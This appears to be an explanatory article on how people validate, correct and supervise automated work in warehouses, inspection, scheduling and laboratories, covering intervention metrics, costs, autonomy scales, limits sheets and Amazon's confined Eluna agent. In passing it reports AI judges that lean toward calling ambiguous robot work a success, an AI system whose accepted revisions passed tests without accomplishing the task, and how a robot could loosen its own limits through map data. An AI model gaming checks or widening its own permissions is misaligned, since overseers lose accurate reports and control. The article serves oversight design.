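# Human validation and correction in automated inspection, warehouse, scheduling and laboratory work

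## The parts of an automated task and the people who check it

Human validation and correction means people checking and fixing the work of machines that otherwise run by themselves. Warehouses, factories, planning offices and laboratories give machines many bounded tasks, such as putting a book on a shelf, which have a stated goal, a stated range of conditions and a result that someone can check. Machines get most of these tasks right, but the remaining errors usually do more harm the later somebody finds them. People therefore nearly always stay involved in some way, though which cases they check, when they check them and how many of the errors they catch all vary.

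### One item, one shelf

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that Amazon uses to put items on shelves, in enough detail to follow a single item through the process. The shelf is a fabric bookcase with dozens of small bins. Elastic bands across the front of each bin keep items from falling out when a mobile robot carries the bookcase away.

The robot's goal is to put the item in a bin so that it stays visible from the front and a worker can find it later, without damaging anything or knocking other items to the floor. Whoever writes the goal also decides what counts as an error. If the goal were only "item in the bin", a crushed box would count as a success.

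In the next step, sensing, four pairs of cameras photograph the bookcase when it arrives, and software turns the images into a flat frontal map of each bin, as if the elastic bands weren't there. The software then uses the map to estimate how much room the robot could make by pushing the contents aside.

The robot then chooses a combination of item, bin and movement from up to 32 items in a buffer beside it and up to 52 bins in front of it, weighing the chance of success against the time an attempt takes. Some combinations are forbidden even if they are likely to succeed; heavy items, for instance, may not go in high bins. These rules are part of the machine's operating limits, the written conditions, actions and goals within which it may act without human approval. A worker at the entrance enforces another part of the limits by checking each item for existing damage and keeping out things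 the robot should not handle, such as liquids.

Two machines place the item in the bin. One hooks the bands open, and the other slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin, pushes the contents aside, and feeds the item in from small conveyor belts on the inside of its gripper.

The robot then has to measure the gap it has made and compare it with the item's width before trying to insert the item. During insertion, it monitors whether the belts stall and how far the gripper closes. If the jaws stay an item's width apart, they are still holding the item.

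The last part of the task is release or referral. If the measurements look right, the robot moves on and the item counts as stored. If the item is still in the gripper, it goes back to the buffer for another attempt. Exceptions are cases that the machine cannot finish or that fall outside its operating limits. Referral means handing a case to a person before the machine acts or before anyone relies on the result. In Amazon's system, an item that the machinery fails to turn to the right angle can go back to the buffer or leave the system for a person to shelve.

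Measurement is the most worrying step. Hudson and colleagues describe a soft toy in a plastic bag that caught on the edge of a bin, folded downwards and fell. Because soft items push back so little, the robot's force and position readings barely showed the problem.

The measurement rules themselves can also be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the rules that decide success in three sets of simulated robot tests. One rule passed a computer mouse as "placed" on its stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm in the air, because the rule checked the command to open the gripper and not what the fingers were doing. The audit found 61 defects across 142 tasks, of which 40 gave credit for work that did not fulfil the instruction and 21 refused credit for work that did. After the researchers repaired the rules and rescored the same attempts, up to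 9.1% of the verdicts on a given robot program changed. Although these tests were simulated, the same error can just as easily occur on a real robot if a command is taken as proof that the action happened.

### Validation, correction and supervision

People do three different jobs around a machine like this.

Validation means checking whether the result was right. At Amazon, tracking software automatically labelled dropped and returned items, and human annotators then checked the outcome of every attempt that Hudson and colleagues analysed. A validator needs to see the result and know the standard, but does not need to be able to operate the robot. Validation happens after the action, either before release or later on an audit sample, which is a random selection of completed cases that people check whether or not the machine flagged them.

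Correction is the repair of one case, such as picking the toy up and shelving it. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines correction in its quality glossary as "action to eliminate a detected nonconformity", with rework as an example. It uses a separate term, corrective action, for removing the cause. Changing how the robot handles soft bags would be corrective action, which is usually an engineer's job. Correction falls to whoever is nearest, or to someone working remotely. DC Velocity's *Human workers take on new roles in a world of warehouse robots* reports that many distribution centres call the workers on site "water spiders" because they dart around the building fixing problems for robots. Robotics 24/7's *How supervised autonomy keeps robot arms moving* describes a Plus One Robotics service in which remote "crew chiefs" step in at any hour when a machine needs help.

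Supervision is watching the machine while it works, with the power to stop it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) gives a very simple example, in which an elevator operator notices a passenger about to step in and presses the button that reverses the closing doors. The operator needs very little information but needs it at once. A validator can check a day's work the next morning, but a delay of two seconds is too long for a supervisor like this one.

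An intervention is any human action that stops, corrects or completes the machine's work. Hudson and colleagues mention clearing a jam, restarting a subsystem and jogging a robot (moving it in small steps with manual controls).

One employee may do all three jobs on the same shift, and small sites probably have little choice, but each job can still fail independently of the others. A worker who handles only the cases a robot flags for help may correct cases all day and validate almost nothing, because they never see the cases the robot marked as finished.

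### Five measures and a thousand items

Suppose a robot shelves 1,000 items, 950 of them correctly. Its success rate, the share of cases with the right result, is 95%.

The robot's log records whether the robot's own check passed each case or flagged it for a person, but it does not contain that figure. A miss is a fault that the check does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag where there is no fault. A silent failure is an error that the machine records as a success, so every miss in this example is a silent failure. The intervention rate is the share of cases in which a person has to act. The example assumes that a person settles every flagged case correctly and handles no others. The table compares a lenient and a strict setting of the check on the same 1,000 items.

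| | Lenient check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Good items passed | 930 | 855 |
| False alarms | 20 | 95 |
| Faults flagged | 10 | 45 |
| Misses, here all silent failures | 40 | 5 |
| Success rate in the robot's log | 97% | 86% |
| Intervention rate | 3% | 14% |
| Share of the 50 faults missed | 80% | 10% |
| Items properly stored after people have dealt with the flags | 960 | 995 |

The lenient check lets 40 of the 50 faults through, but a manager who saw only the log and the staffing bill would choose it because it shows more successes and sends 30 cases to people, compared with 140 for the strict check. Its intervention rate is low partly because nobody is alerted to the faults it misses. Whether the strict check is worth having depends on how the cost of a badly stored item compares with the cost of 110 more human checks. This is a question of where to set the referral threshold, the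 estimated chance of error above which a case goes to a person.

The number of correct verdicts is a poor basis for comparing the two checks. The lenient check is correct 940 times and the strict one 900 times, but a check that never flagged anything would be correct 950 times. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, rejects overall accuracy as a headline figure because it misleads when one outcome is much more common than the other. Bedi instead measures the share of real failures that a detector finds among cases the robot has logged as successes.

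The experiment behind that choice also shows why a robot's own check can be so poor. Bedi simulated a two-armed robot pushing a peg into a socket, disturbed the objects to make some attempts fail, and kept 500 attempts that had passed the robot's check, which used only readings from its own body. In 159 of the 500, the peg was not in place. A second detector, which used the speeds of the arm joints, found 65% of the failures in a held-out test, and a third, which used a camera image of the final scene, found 94%. Bedi treats the 65% as optimistic because the simulated joints had no sensor noise and the differences that revealed the failures were tiny. Two simulated tasks cannot settle much about real factories, but an arm can plausibly make nearly the same motions whether or not the peg goes in, so a person or a device has to look at the peg itself.

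The terms in this field are easy to confuse. Bedi calls an unnoticed error a "false success". Song and colleagues call it a "phantom success", and they use "silent failure" for the opposite mistake, in which a rule marks good work as failed.

Researchers use several valid definitions of intervention rate, so a figure such as "5%" in a supplier's brochure is ambiguous unless the definition is given. *Recova* (2026), a paper on how robots recover from failed attempts, reports the share of attempts in which a person took over and, separately, the share of time under human control. In one 14-minute session on four robot stations, the robots' task program completed 22 of 31 attempts, and people were in control for 11% of the combined station time. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) uses only time, averaging across attempts the fraction of time steps with an intervention under way.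 If one of ten 100-second attempts needs 50 seconds of help, the intervention rate is 10% by attempts and 5% by time. *Habilis-β* (2026) counts an event whenever the robot cannot continue without outside help, including when it exceeds a time limit or an operator hits the emergency stop.

### Automation and autonomy

In automation a machine performs a fixed step, while in autonomy it chooses among actions. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, treat autonomy as the part of automation that involves active decision making. The welding robot in their example adjusts its own motor commands through feedback, but it is still automated rather than autonomous because engineers arranged the factory around it, foresaw the variations it would meet and wrote the responses in advance. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) classes the driverless underground train as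 automated too. For warehouses, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Can Improve How Humans and Robots Work* contrasts guided vehicles, which follow predefined paths, with mobile robots that plan their own routes.

Amazon's shelf robot involves both fixed steps and choices. The belt that brings it an item performs a fixed step, while selecting the item, bin and movement involves choice. A validator can check a fixed step against its one expected result. After a choice, the item may be safe and undamaged but in a poorly chosen bin, and a person has to decide whether that counts as an error.

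Most real machines are partly autonomous. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes autonomy as a continuum that depends on how far people let the system choose its own actions "within a specified operating envelope". Engineers have built several scales of autonomy on that idea.

Official definitions differ from this usage and from each other. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, quoted in *Autonomous systems* by the Bavarian research institute bidt, calls a system autonomous if it can modify its own intended domain of use or its goal without outside control. By that test the shelf robot is not autonomous, even though it chooses among bins. Under the European Union's new machinery rules, a mobile machine is autonomous if its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt objects that this wording makes a machine stop being autonomous when a safety function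 fails, when it would be more natural to say that it has stopped being safe. A buyer who reads "autonomous" on a data sheet should ask which actions the machine may choose and who can change its goals.

### The origin of supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, watches and steps in, while a computer handles the details. The classic statement is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. In *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, Sheridan traces the idea to a 1967 paper he wrote with Ferrell, when signal delays made distant arms hard to steer by hand. An operator could avoid the problem by sending an instruction and letting the remote machine carry it out. The name comes from office supervision, in which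 a boss gives general directions and the staff work out the details and send back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy later described the human role as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, which is broader than the everyday sense of supervision as watching and stopping. As Sheridan points out, the operator need not be far from the machine, and the scheme fits a robot across the room as well as one on the seabed.

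### Four kinds of work

Warehouse robots pick, carry and shelve items, and a person can usually see a bad result by looking in the bin or on the floor. In inspection of products and infrastructure, by contrast, the machine's output is a judgement about whether a part or structure has a defect. Scheduling software assigns jobs to people, machines and hours, often as a recommendation that a planner can override. Laboratory robots measure out liquids, run protocols and record readings, and an error in an early step can affect every later reading.

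## Deciding whether a task suits automation

Whether a task suits automation depends largely on whether people can tell good work from bad and what they can do after a mistake, so a machine that does the job well in a demonstration may still be the wrong choice. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, links the rapid progress of AI in software partly to the fact that programs can check most results automatically and a failed attempt is easy to reset. Both are less often true of physical work, so a site has to find out which of its jobs come close to meeting these conditions.

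Whether a job suits automation depends mostly on seven conditions. People should be able to observe the result soon and measure it without relying on the machine they are judging, and they should have agreed how much error they will accept. The volume should be high, and staff should know how much the work varies. They should also be able to retry or undo a failed attempt, and to take over in time.

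### What goes wrong when a job fails a test

Errors accumulate when the results of a task are known late. If a robot handles 200 items an hour and starts getting 5% of them wrong, there are 10 bad items to fix if someone notices within the hour, but 5,000 if nobody notices until a stock count 500 working hours later.

If the only measurement comes from the machine, its errors go unnoticed, as when Bedi's simulated robot passed 159 attempts with the peg out of place. Adding a second AI model only partly solves this. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that models judging robot work from images tend to choose "success" when the evidence is ambiguous. It also describes a simulated test in which researchers removed the success signals from two robot-control systems, which then had to determine when to stop without them. Their average scores fell from 83.2 to 63.5 and from 42.0 to 26.1. The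 same problem occurs in laboratories. The team behind the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, corrected its count of successful compounds after other scientists disputed the automated analysis.

Unless managers agree on a tolerance before they see the results, they can use the same results to support opposite conclusions. The tolerance should cover time as well as quality. In one recount that the Grid Robotics survey cites, a system's success rate fell from 47.1% to 1.0% when researchers applied the test's own step limit, because 97 of its 99 successes had come after that limit.

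Low volume makes a task less suitable for automation because the set-up cost is spread over fewer items and rare errors take longer to appear. A machine with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of processing 100 items without a mistake, so an error-free trial of that size is weak evidence of reliability. Grid Robotics predicts that small batches will become worth automating once robots can be given new tasks by instruction instead of reprogramming. That may happen, but in one test it cites, AI coding agents controlling a real robot arm took about 30 minutes on tasks that a person finishes in 20 seconds.

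If nobody knows how much the work varies, the trials before launch will probably cover the wrong cases. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) warn against assuming that a robot's skill carries over to new objects or places unless someone has shown that it does. The machine varies too, as motors heat up, cameras shift and gripper pads wear. In a simulation study that Grid Robotics cites, changes to hardware and set-up alone, at their most severe, cut the combined success rate of eight robot models from 93.2% to 50.9%.

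A job that allows retries can be automated with a much less reliable machine. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, allowing a second attempt gets 99% of items done, provided that the machine detects the first failure and does not fail again for the same reason. *Mulligan* (2026) describes an experiment that combined retries with human help. Robots learned three real tasks, such as threading a nut, while an operator watched every attempt and could take over. Robot and operator together completed 98% of 1,009 attempts, although the robots' own success rates started low. An attempt still failed if an object fell off the table, because the operator had no way to recover from that.

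Taking over also takes time, since a person has to notice the problem, understand it and act. A delivery robot can often wait on the pavement while this happens. A company filing cited in *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economics of delivery robots, describes remote operators who help with intersections and blocked paths, and nearby employees who go out to robots that are damaged or low on battery. If a job cannot wait, the person is responsible for errors they cannot prevent.

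### The tests applied to four jobs

The table shows how a typical site might answer. The entry marked "hardest" in each column is the most likely to determine how much human checking the job needs.

| Test | Shelf storage | Defect inspection | Shift scheduling | Liquid handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result visible soon | Yes, within seconds | **Hardest:** a missed flaw may surface months later | Partly: gaps show on the day, fatigue later | Partly: volumes at once if someone measures them, effects later |
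| Independent measurement | Yes, by looking in the bin | Partly, with a second inspection method | Partly, from attendance and overtime records | Yes, by weighing |
| Agreed tolerance | Yes | Usually, with disputes over borderline flaws | **Hardest:** people want different things from a roster | Yes, as a percentage of the volume |
| High volume | Yes | Yes on a production line, no for a single bridge | No, a few rosters a month | Yes for routine tests, no for one-off experiments |
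| Known variation | **Hardest:** products and bin contents keep changing | Partly: new kinds of defect appear | Partly: absences are common but hard to predict | Mostly, apart from thick or foaming liquids |
| Retry or undo | Usually, unless the item breaks | Yes, until the part ships | Yes, until staff make plans around the roster | **Hardest:** nobody can separate the liquids again |
| Takeover in time | Yes, the robot can stop | Yes, if parts wait before shipping | Yes, there are usually days to spare | Between steps, but rarely during one |

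Shelf storage suits automation in nearly every respect except variation. New products keep arriving, and every item that goes into a bin changes the space left for the next one. Even an ordinary product can be awkward to store, like the bagged soft toy that folded over the edge of a bin. A site can exclude items it knows to be troublesome, but the robot will still face some unexpected problems.

The problem in inspection is that people learn of missed defects late. Someone can re-examine a rejected part the same day, but a part with a missed crack leaves the factory with the good ones. Customer complaints reveal such misses slowly and incompletely, so the factory needs a quicker way to detect them, such as sending parts with known defects down the line.

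An understaffed shift is plainly wrong, but two fully staffed, legal rosters can differ in cost and in how they share out weekends. A hospital manager and a nurse might prefer different ones, and more data won't settle the disagreement. They have to agree on the trade-off before anyone can call the software's roster good.

Liquid-handling errors are difficult to correct because a wrong dose mixes with whatever is already in the tube. The laboratory has to throw the tube away, and if it held the last of a patient's sample, the work cannot be repeated. A trial run with water lets staff find mistakes before they ruin any samples.

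A task that fails one test may still suit automation if the site adds a camera, excludes some items or holds finished work until someone has checked it. A task is much harder to make suitable when nobody can say what a good result is, because then there is nothing to measure. If nobody can undo an action or interrupt it in time, a person should approve it beforehand or people should do it themselves.

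### Working out the cost per item

A job can pass the tests and still cost more to automate than to do by hand. Suppose a worker costs $0.60 per item and gets 0.5% of items wrong, and each error costs $20 to fix. The machine costs $0.25 per item, gets 1% wrong, and sends 5% to a person as exceptions, at $1.50 each.

| Cost per item | By hand | Automated |
|---|---|---|
| Labour or machine | $0.60 | $0.25 |
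| Exceptions | none | 5% × $1.50 = $0.075 |
| Errors | 0.5% × $20 = $0.10 | 1% × $20 = $0.20 |
| Total | $0.70 | $0.525 |

The machine saves $0.175 per item despite making twice as many errors. Subtracting the machine and exception costs from the manual total leaves $0.375 per item for errors. At $20 per error, the saving disappears when the machine's error rate reaches 1.875%.

That margin is small if the error rate comes from the machine's own log. If the log records only half the errors, a logged rate of 1% is really 2%, and the automated cost rises to $0.725. The saving is much less sensitive to exceptions, so a site that worries mainly about how often the robot needs help is focusing on the less costly problem. With errors at 1%, the share of items that need a person could rise from 5% to nearly 17% before the two methods cost the same.

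The result also depends on volume. Suppose $0.20 of the machine's $0.25 cost per item comes from spreading a fixed $200,000 a year over a million items. If volume falls to about 533,000 items a year, the fixed cost per item rises to $0.375 and the saving disappears.

An average also does not show how bad the worst error is. A $20 figure may be fair for misplaced books, but it would be badly wrong for a job in which most errors cost nothing and one in a thousand injures somebody.

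### Stand-in measures

A stand-in measure is a figure that people track because it is easier to get than the result they want. For example, they might track items per hour instead of items properly stored. The two usually rise together at first, so the stand-in looks reasonable. But someone who tunes the machine to raise the stand-in may do so in a way that leaves the real result unchanged or makes it worse.

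Suppose the robot above handles 100 items an hour with a 1% error rate, and an engineer speeds it up to 120 items an hour with a 3% error rate. Throughput rises by 20%. The extra 20 items save at most $14 of manual work an hour, but errors rise from 1 an hour to 3.6, which costs another $52. A manager who looked only at throughput would therefore approve a change that loses at least $38 an hour.

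*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a simulated study in which an AI system revised a robot's skills over 123 rounds. The revisions the system accepted kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task they were for. The study concluded that "the number of accepted changes measures activity, not progress".

Warehouses also often judge automation by the number of robots on the floor. Podwojewski (2026), in *How To Scale Warehouse Robotics From Pilot Projects To Full Production*, advises them to judge it instead by whether the operation can adapt and keep up its performance. The intervention rate can also mislead, as it did with the lenient check on 1,000 items. In scheduling, software that minimises overtime may do so by leaving no slack for illness, and the cost then appears in somebody else's budget.

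Nothing solves this problem completely, but it helps to check some finished work directly as well as using the convenient figure. The people who tune the machine should not choose which cases are checked.

### Fitts's list and what remains of it

The best-known attempt to divide work between people and machines is a 1951 list in a report on air navigation and traffic control edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. According to the list, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long-term memory, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and using judgement. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. Researchers nicknamed the list MABA-MABA, for "men are better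 at, machines are better at".

Using the list to assign each part of a job to people or machines, depending on which does it better, assumes that technology can simply replace people. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reports that the researchers Dekker and Woods criticise this assumption. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) calls it the "substitution myth", because automation also changes the work that remains. The same paper describes a related paradox, in which organisations install automatic controls because they outperform people, and then ask people to monitor them.

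The cost example shows the effect on a small scale. A worker who once shelved 1,000 items now handles the 50 that the robot could not, which are slippery, crushed or badly packed. That is partly why an exception costs $1.50 and an ordinary item costs $0.60. The worker may also have to watch the robot and clear its jams, and gets less practice at the ordinary work that will come back if the robot breaks down. A plan that deducted 95% of the labour would not account for these changes.

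The objection is a convincing reason not to use the list as a staffing plan, but the comparison is still useful. The list works better on the parts of a job than on whole jobs. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) separates gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and notes that designers can either fix who does each part in advance or let the division change with the situation and the operator's mental load. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) considers who does what in a physical task where a person and a robot share control of position and force.

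Some entries need fresh evidence, since software now recognises many patterns that only people could recognise in 1951. Judgement still looks like a human strength in at least one respect, which is recognising when there is too little evidence to answer a question. Grid Robotics reports that, on a test of questions that a robot's observations could not answer, people recognised 91% as unanswerable and the best AI model recognised 43%. A machine that cannot tell when it lacks evidence will also be poor at deciding when to ask for help.

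### What is in commercial use

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted more than 600,000 new industrial robots in 2025, which brought the number in operation to 5 million. Suppliers also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, including 117,000 for transport and logistics. Rivière and Denain point out that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripted routines or work under remote control, so these totals are poor evidence of how much robots decide for themselves.

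In February 2026, Rivière and Denain graded 14 tasks by the best robot they could find for each. Only two had reached full commercial production: picking and placing varied items in warehouses, and underwater navigation for work such as pipeline inspection. Food delivery and carrying people around buildings were at the pilot stage. Sorting packages, folding laundry and tidying bedrooms worked in the laboratory. The other seven, including connecting cables inside a computer and assembling furniture, were further behind. Rivière and Denain explain much of the difference by how much error each task allows. For example, being 10 cm off does no harm when a robot is crossing a room, but it does matter when the robot is reaching for a glass.

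Companies also publish their own figures, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* collects many of them. Figure AI says its humanoid robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and contributed to more than 30,000 vehicles, and Agility Robotics says its robots have moved more than 100,000 containers for the logistics company GXO. Neither figure shows how much human help the robots needed.

Companies often do not disclose how many times people intervene. The Grid Robotics survey gives no overall percentage of companies that disclose intervention counts, but its review by sector found none disclosed for manufacturing. In logistics, Amazon has said that people take over items its picking robot cannot handle, but not how often this happens. Some home-robot companies disclose that remote experts help. The filing in *CostNav* estimates that the company's robots can navigate over 80% of their environment autonomously,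 but the number of interventions cannot be calculated from that figure.

Rivière and Denain cite a 24-hour run in which a robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human interventions. They base their figure for warehouse picking, over 99% and possibly 99.9%, on interviews with roboticists. For underwater vehicles, which have no published reliability figures, they infer a rate well above 99% from years of commercial use. That inference is weaker than it looks, because continued use shows only that the vehicles and the people who help them pay for themselves together. For instance, the robot in the cost example would still break even if it needed help with one item in six.

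Grid Robotics wants interventions per task, or per shift for continuous work, to be reported as standard alongside reliability. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* adds that a report should describe the detector that triggers requests for help, because changing its threshold changes the count. Buyers could also ask for a continuous run like the one in *Habilis-β*. In that test, a robot repeats the same task for a fixed period, typically an hour, while researchers record its output and interventions.

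## Bounded and broader autonomy, and how to set the limits

A low intervention count shows that a machine rarely needed help, but not how much it was free to do. For example, the Dyna Robotics machine that folded napkins for 24 hours without help did only one job, with one kind of object. Under bounded autonomy, a machine chooses its actions within limits it cannot change. Under broader autonomy, it may also take on new kinds of task, choose or revise its goals, or extend its own permissions.

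### Six dimensions of freedom

The table separates six ways in which a machine can have more or less freedom, using a warehouse robot as the example.

| Dimension | Bounded | Broader |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Carries shelf units to picking stations | Attempts any job a worker describes |
| Conditions | One mapped floor with known lighting | Any building it can enter |
| Choice of goals | People set each destination | Decides for itself what the warehouse needs |
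| Permitted actions | Lift, carry, lower, wait | Anything it can find a way to do, including giving orders to other machines |
| Running time without review | One shift | Until somebody objects |
| Power to change the limits | None | Can raise its own speed limit or give itself a new tool |

A machine can be free in one respect and tightly restricted in others. A driverless underground train may run all day without help, but only along its track. A household robot that attempts any chore may need help every five minutes. The intervention rate is therefore a poor guide to how broad a machine's autonomy is.

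The power to change the limits matters most, because a machine that has it can remove every other restriction. It is also easy to grant by accident. For example, a robot with no access to its speed settings may still be able to raise its own speed limit by marking an area as free of people on the map that the speed rule uses. Whoever writes the limits has to protect the data they depend on as well as the settings.

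Everyday usage mostly ignores these distinctions. *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* (Dent, 2026) is about a machine that employees direct in plain language. The robot may well navigate on its own, but staff set its goals.

### Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles contains a ten-level scale that later researchers often borrowed. At level 1 the person makes the whole decision, and at levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options or recommends one. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it announces its choice in time for the person to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts alone, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. The scale describes who decides and what the person is told, but not the conditions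 the system works in or the range of tasks it handles, so a thermostat and a driverless lorry could both be at level 8.

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) assigns a separate level of automation to each of four stages of work, from gathering information to carrying out the action. An inspection system might photograph parts and measure cracks without help but leave a person to decide whether to reject a part. Separate levels are more informative than a single overall level, but they don't specify where the machine may work, for how long, or who can change its limits.

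The driving levels in SAE International's standard J3016 run from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can stop watching but must take over on request, and at level 4 the vehicle deals with its own failures. Levels 1 to 4 apply only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system was designed for. Level 5 has no such restriction. The domain is the standard's most useful idea for warehouses and factories, but a system's level does not show how large its domain is. A shuttle confined to one loop of a university campus can be at level 4, while a car that handles motorways across a whole country is at level 3.

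Laboratories have a similar scale. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists five levels: assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. It places a few platforms at the fourth level, where the system designs, runs and analyses experiments with minimal human intervention. One is the A-Lab, whose team had to correct its count of successful compounds, so a high level does not guarantee sound measurements. Wu and colleagues also note that laboratories often hard-code their robot arms for objects in exact positions. Software with wide freedom to choose experiments, and sometimes to change their goals during a run, may therefore control an arm that can barely handle a misplaced vial.

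*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The levels are based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level as a design choice separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still have to wait for approval. The scale doesn't account for how much damage the agent's permissions allow. Someone watching an agent is an observer whether the agent can only read stock records or can order stock.

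A single scale of automation levels has advantages. It is easy to write into a contract, and it suits driving, where the driver mostly needs to know whether to watch the road. It also helps predict how people will perform. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but left people worse at coping when the automation failed. When a site moves up a level, its staff will probably take over more slowly or less well.

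In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) reject the idea that autonomy varies along one dimension. A simple count supports them. Even if each of the six dimensions had only two settings, there would be 64 combinations, too many to distinguish with a ranking from 1 to 5. A ranking also implies that the highest level is the one to aim for, but a warehouse may have no use for a robot that picks its own goals. A level is a reasonable shorthand for who has to watch and who has to act, but a site needs a list to specify what the machine may do.

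### A sample limits sheet

A limits sheet should be specific enough for someone to tell from the records whether the robot broke a limit. The sample below is for a mobile robot that carries shelf units in a building where people also work. The speeds, lighting range and number of robots come from an example in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* by Negri (2026), a safety manager at Amazon Robotics. The other figures are illustrative.

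| Item | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry shelf units between storage area B and picking stations 1 to 8 | Fleet software rejects other jobs |
| Zones | Area B and the marked lanes; never fire exits or the repair bay | Safety controller with a locked map |
| Conditions | Dry, level floor; 1,000 to 10,000 lux; at most 40 robots per zone | Shift lead checks the floor and lights; fleet software counts robots |
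| Loads | Up to 400 kg and 2.2 m high; no hazardous liquids | Weight sensor; worker at the loading point |
| Speeds | 2.0 m/s at most; 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person; 0.5 m/s within 1 m | Safety controller |
| Actions | Lift, carry, lower, wait, charge, call for help; no pushing obstacles aside | The robot has no other commands |
| Stop conditions | Person within braking distance, sensor fault, shifted load, position error above 0.2 m, loss of radio contact | Safety controller |
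| Restart | Only after a person has checked the area | Reset button on the robot |
| Running time | Eight hours, then a review of all stops and an audit sample | Fleet software stops issuing jobs |
| Amendments | Safety engineer and operations manager sign together; a shift lead may tighten a limit but not loosen it | Neither the robot nor its planning software has write access |

The right-hand column shows whether each limit is enforced. If it is blank, the limit depends on everyone remembering it. The amendment rule deliberately makes limits easier to tighten than to loosen, because wrongly tightening one usually reduces throughput somewhat, while wrongly loosening one can injure somebody. Loosening a limit after release should also require new evidence.

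Some limits depend on each other. Suppose a robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 2 m/s every second. It needs 1.2 m to stop from 2.0 m/s, 0.35 m from 1.0 m/s, and about 0.11 m from 0.5 m/s. At 2.0 m/s, its full speed, it would hit a person who stepped out 1 m ahead. If a heavier load halves this deceleration, the stopping distance from full speed grows to 2.2 m, which is more than the 2 m at which the robot has to be down to 1.0 m/s. The speeds therefore need to be recalculated before anyone raises the load limit.

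### Confining a language model

A limits sheet is harder to write for a language model, because a model that can answer a stock query can also attempt almost any other task involving text or code. Liu, Sreekar and colleagues (2026), in *Eluna*, describe how Amazon confines such a model to warehouse procedures. Eluna diagnoses faults on robotic conveyor lines and processes tickets, which are written requests to deal with stock for reasons such as expiry dates, damage or recalls.

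Amazon starts from the standard operating procedure, the written steps that staff already follow, and encodes it as a graph. Each node is something to observe, a cause to diagnose, a figure to calculate, a condition to check or an action to take. The arrows between nodes never form a loop, and some can be followed only when several earlier checks have given the required results. The ticket procedure has 46 nodes and the conveyor procedure has 63.

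The model receives only a small part of this at a time. When an event starts a case, a search tool returns only the nodes that the procedure could reach from there, with a brief description of each. The model gets a node's full instructions when it starts work on that node. The main agent can delegate work on a node to a sub-agent, which receives only that node's instructions and cannot create other sub-agents. Only the main agent can take actions, because their order and preconditions depend on the rest of the graph. Each procedure includes its own tools, so the agent has only those for the current kind of case.

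Showing the steps one at a time also improved accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared the full design on conveyor scenarios with a single agent that used the same model but saw the whole procedure from the start. The full design got every action right in about 15% more scenarios, in relative terms, and most of the gain came from showing the steps this way.

These restrictions differ in strength. A model with no tool for ordering stock cannot order it, but a model that sees one step at a time can still misread that step. Liu and colleagues say the graph guides the agent towards compliance, which is weaker than forcing it to comply. Eluna's agents also have a general Python interpreter, so a site that copies the design should control which files and networks the interpreter can reach.

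The researchers tested the ticket system by having Eluna process 410 open tickets from one warehouse on one day, using live stock data. The right answer depended on what was in stock at that moment, so there was no answer key to check against. Three experienced operations staff per batch read each ticket, its attached messages and Eluna's reasoning, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. They judged 94.4% correct. Eluna approved 84.1% of the tickets for consolidation, which sends a worker to pick and inspect the items, and 96.7% of these approvals were correct (its precision). It sent 2.2% of the tickets to manual handling because they fell outside the procedure.

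Those percentages come to about 23 wrong solutions and 9 referrals. Even if all nine referrals were among the wrong solutions, at least 14 wrong solutions went through without a referral. Eluna needed very little help and worked within tight limits, but those limits did not protect against errors on tickets within them.

The 94.4% figure is uncertain by about two percentage points either way from sampling error alone, and one day at one site may not be typical. Only one reviewer judged each ticket, so nobody knows how often the reviewers would have disagreed. Reading the agent's reasoning before judging its answer could also have made them more lenient.

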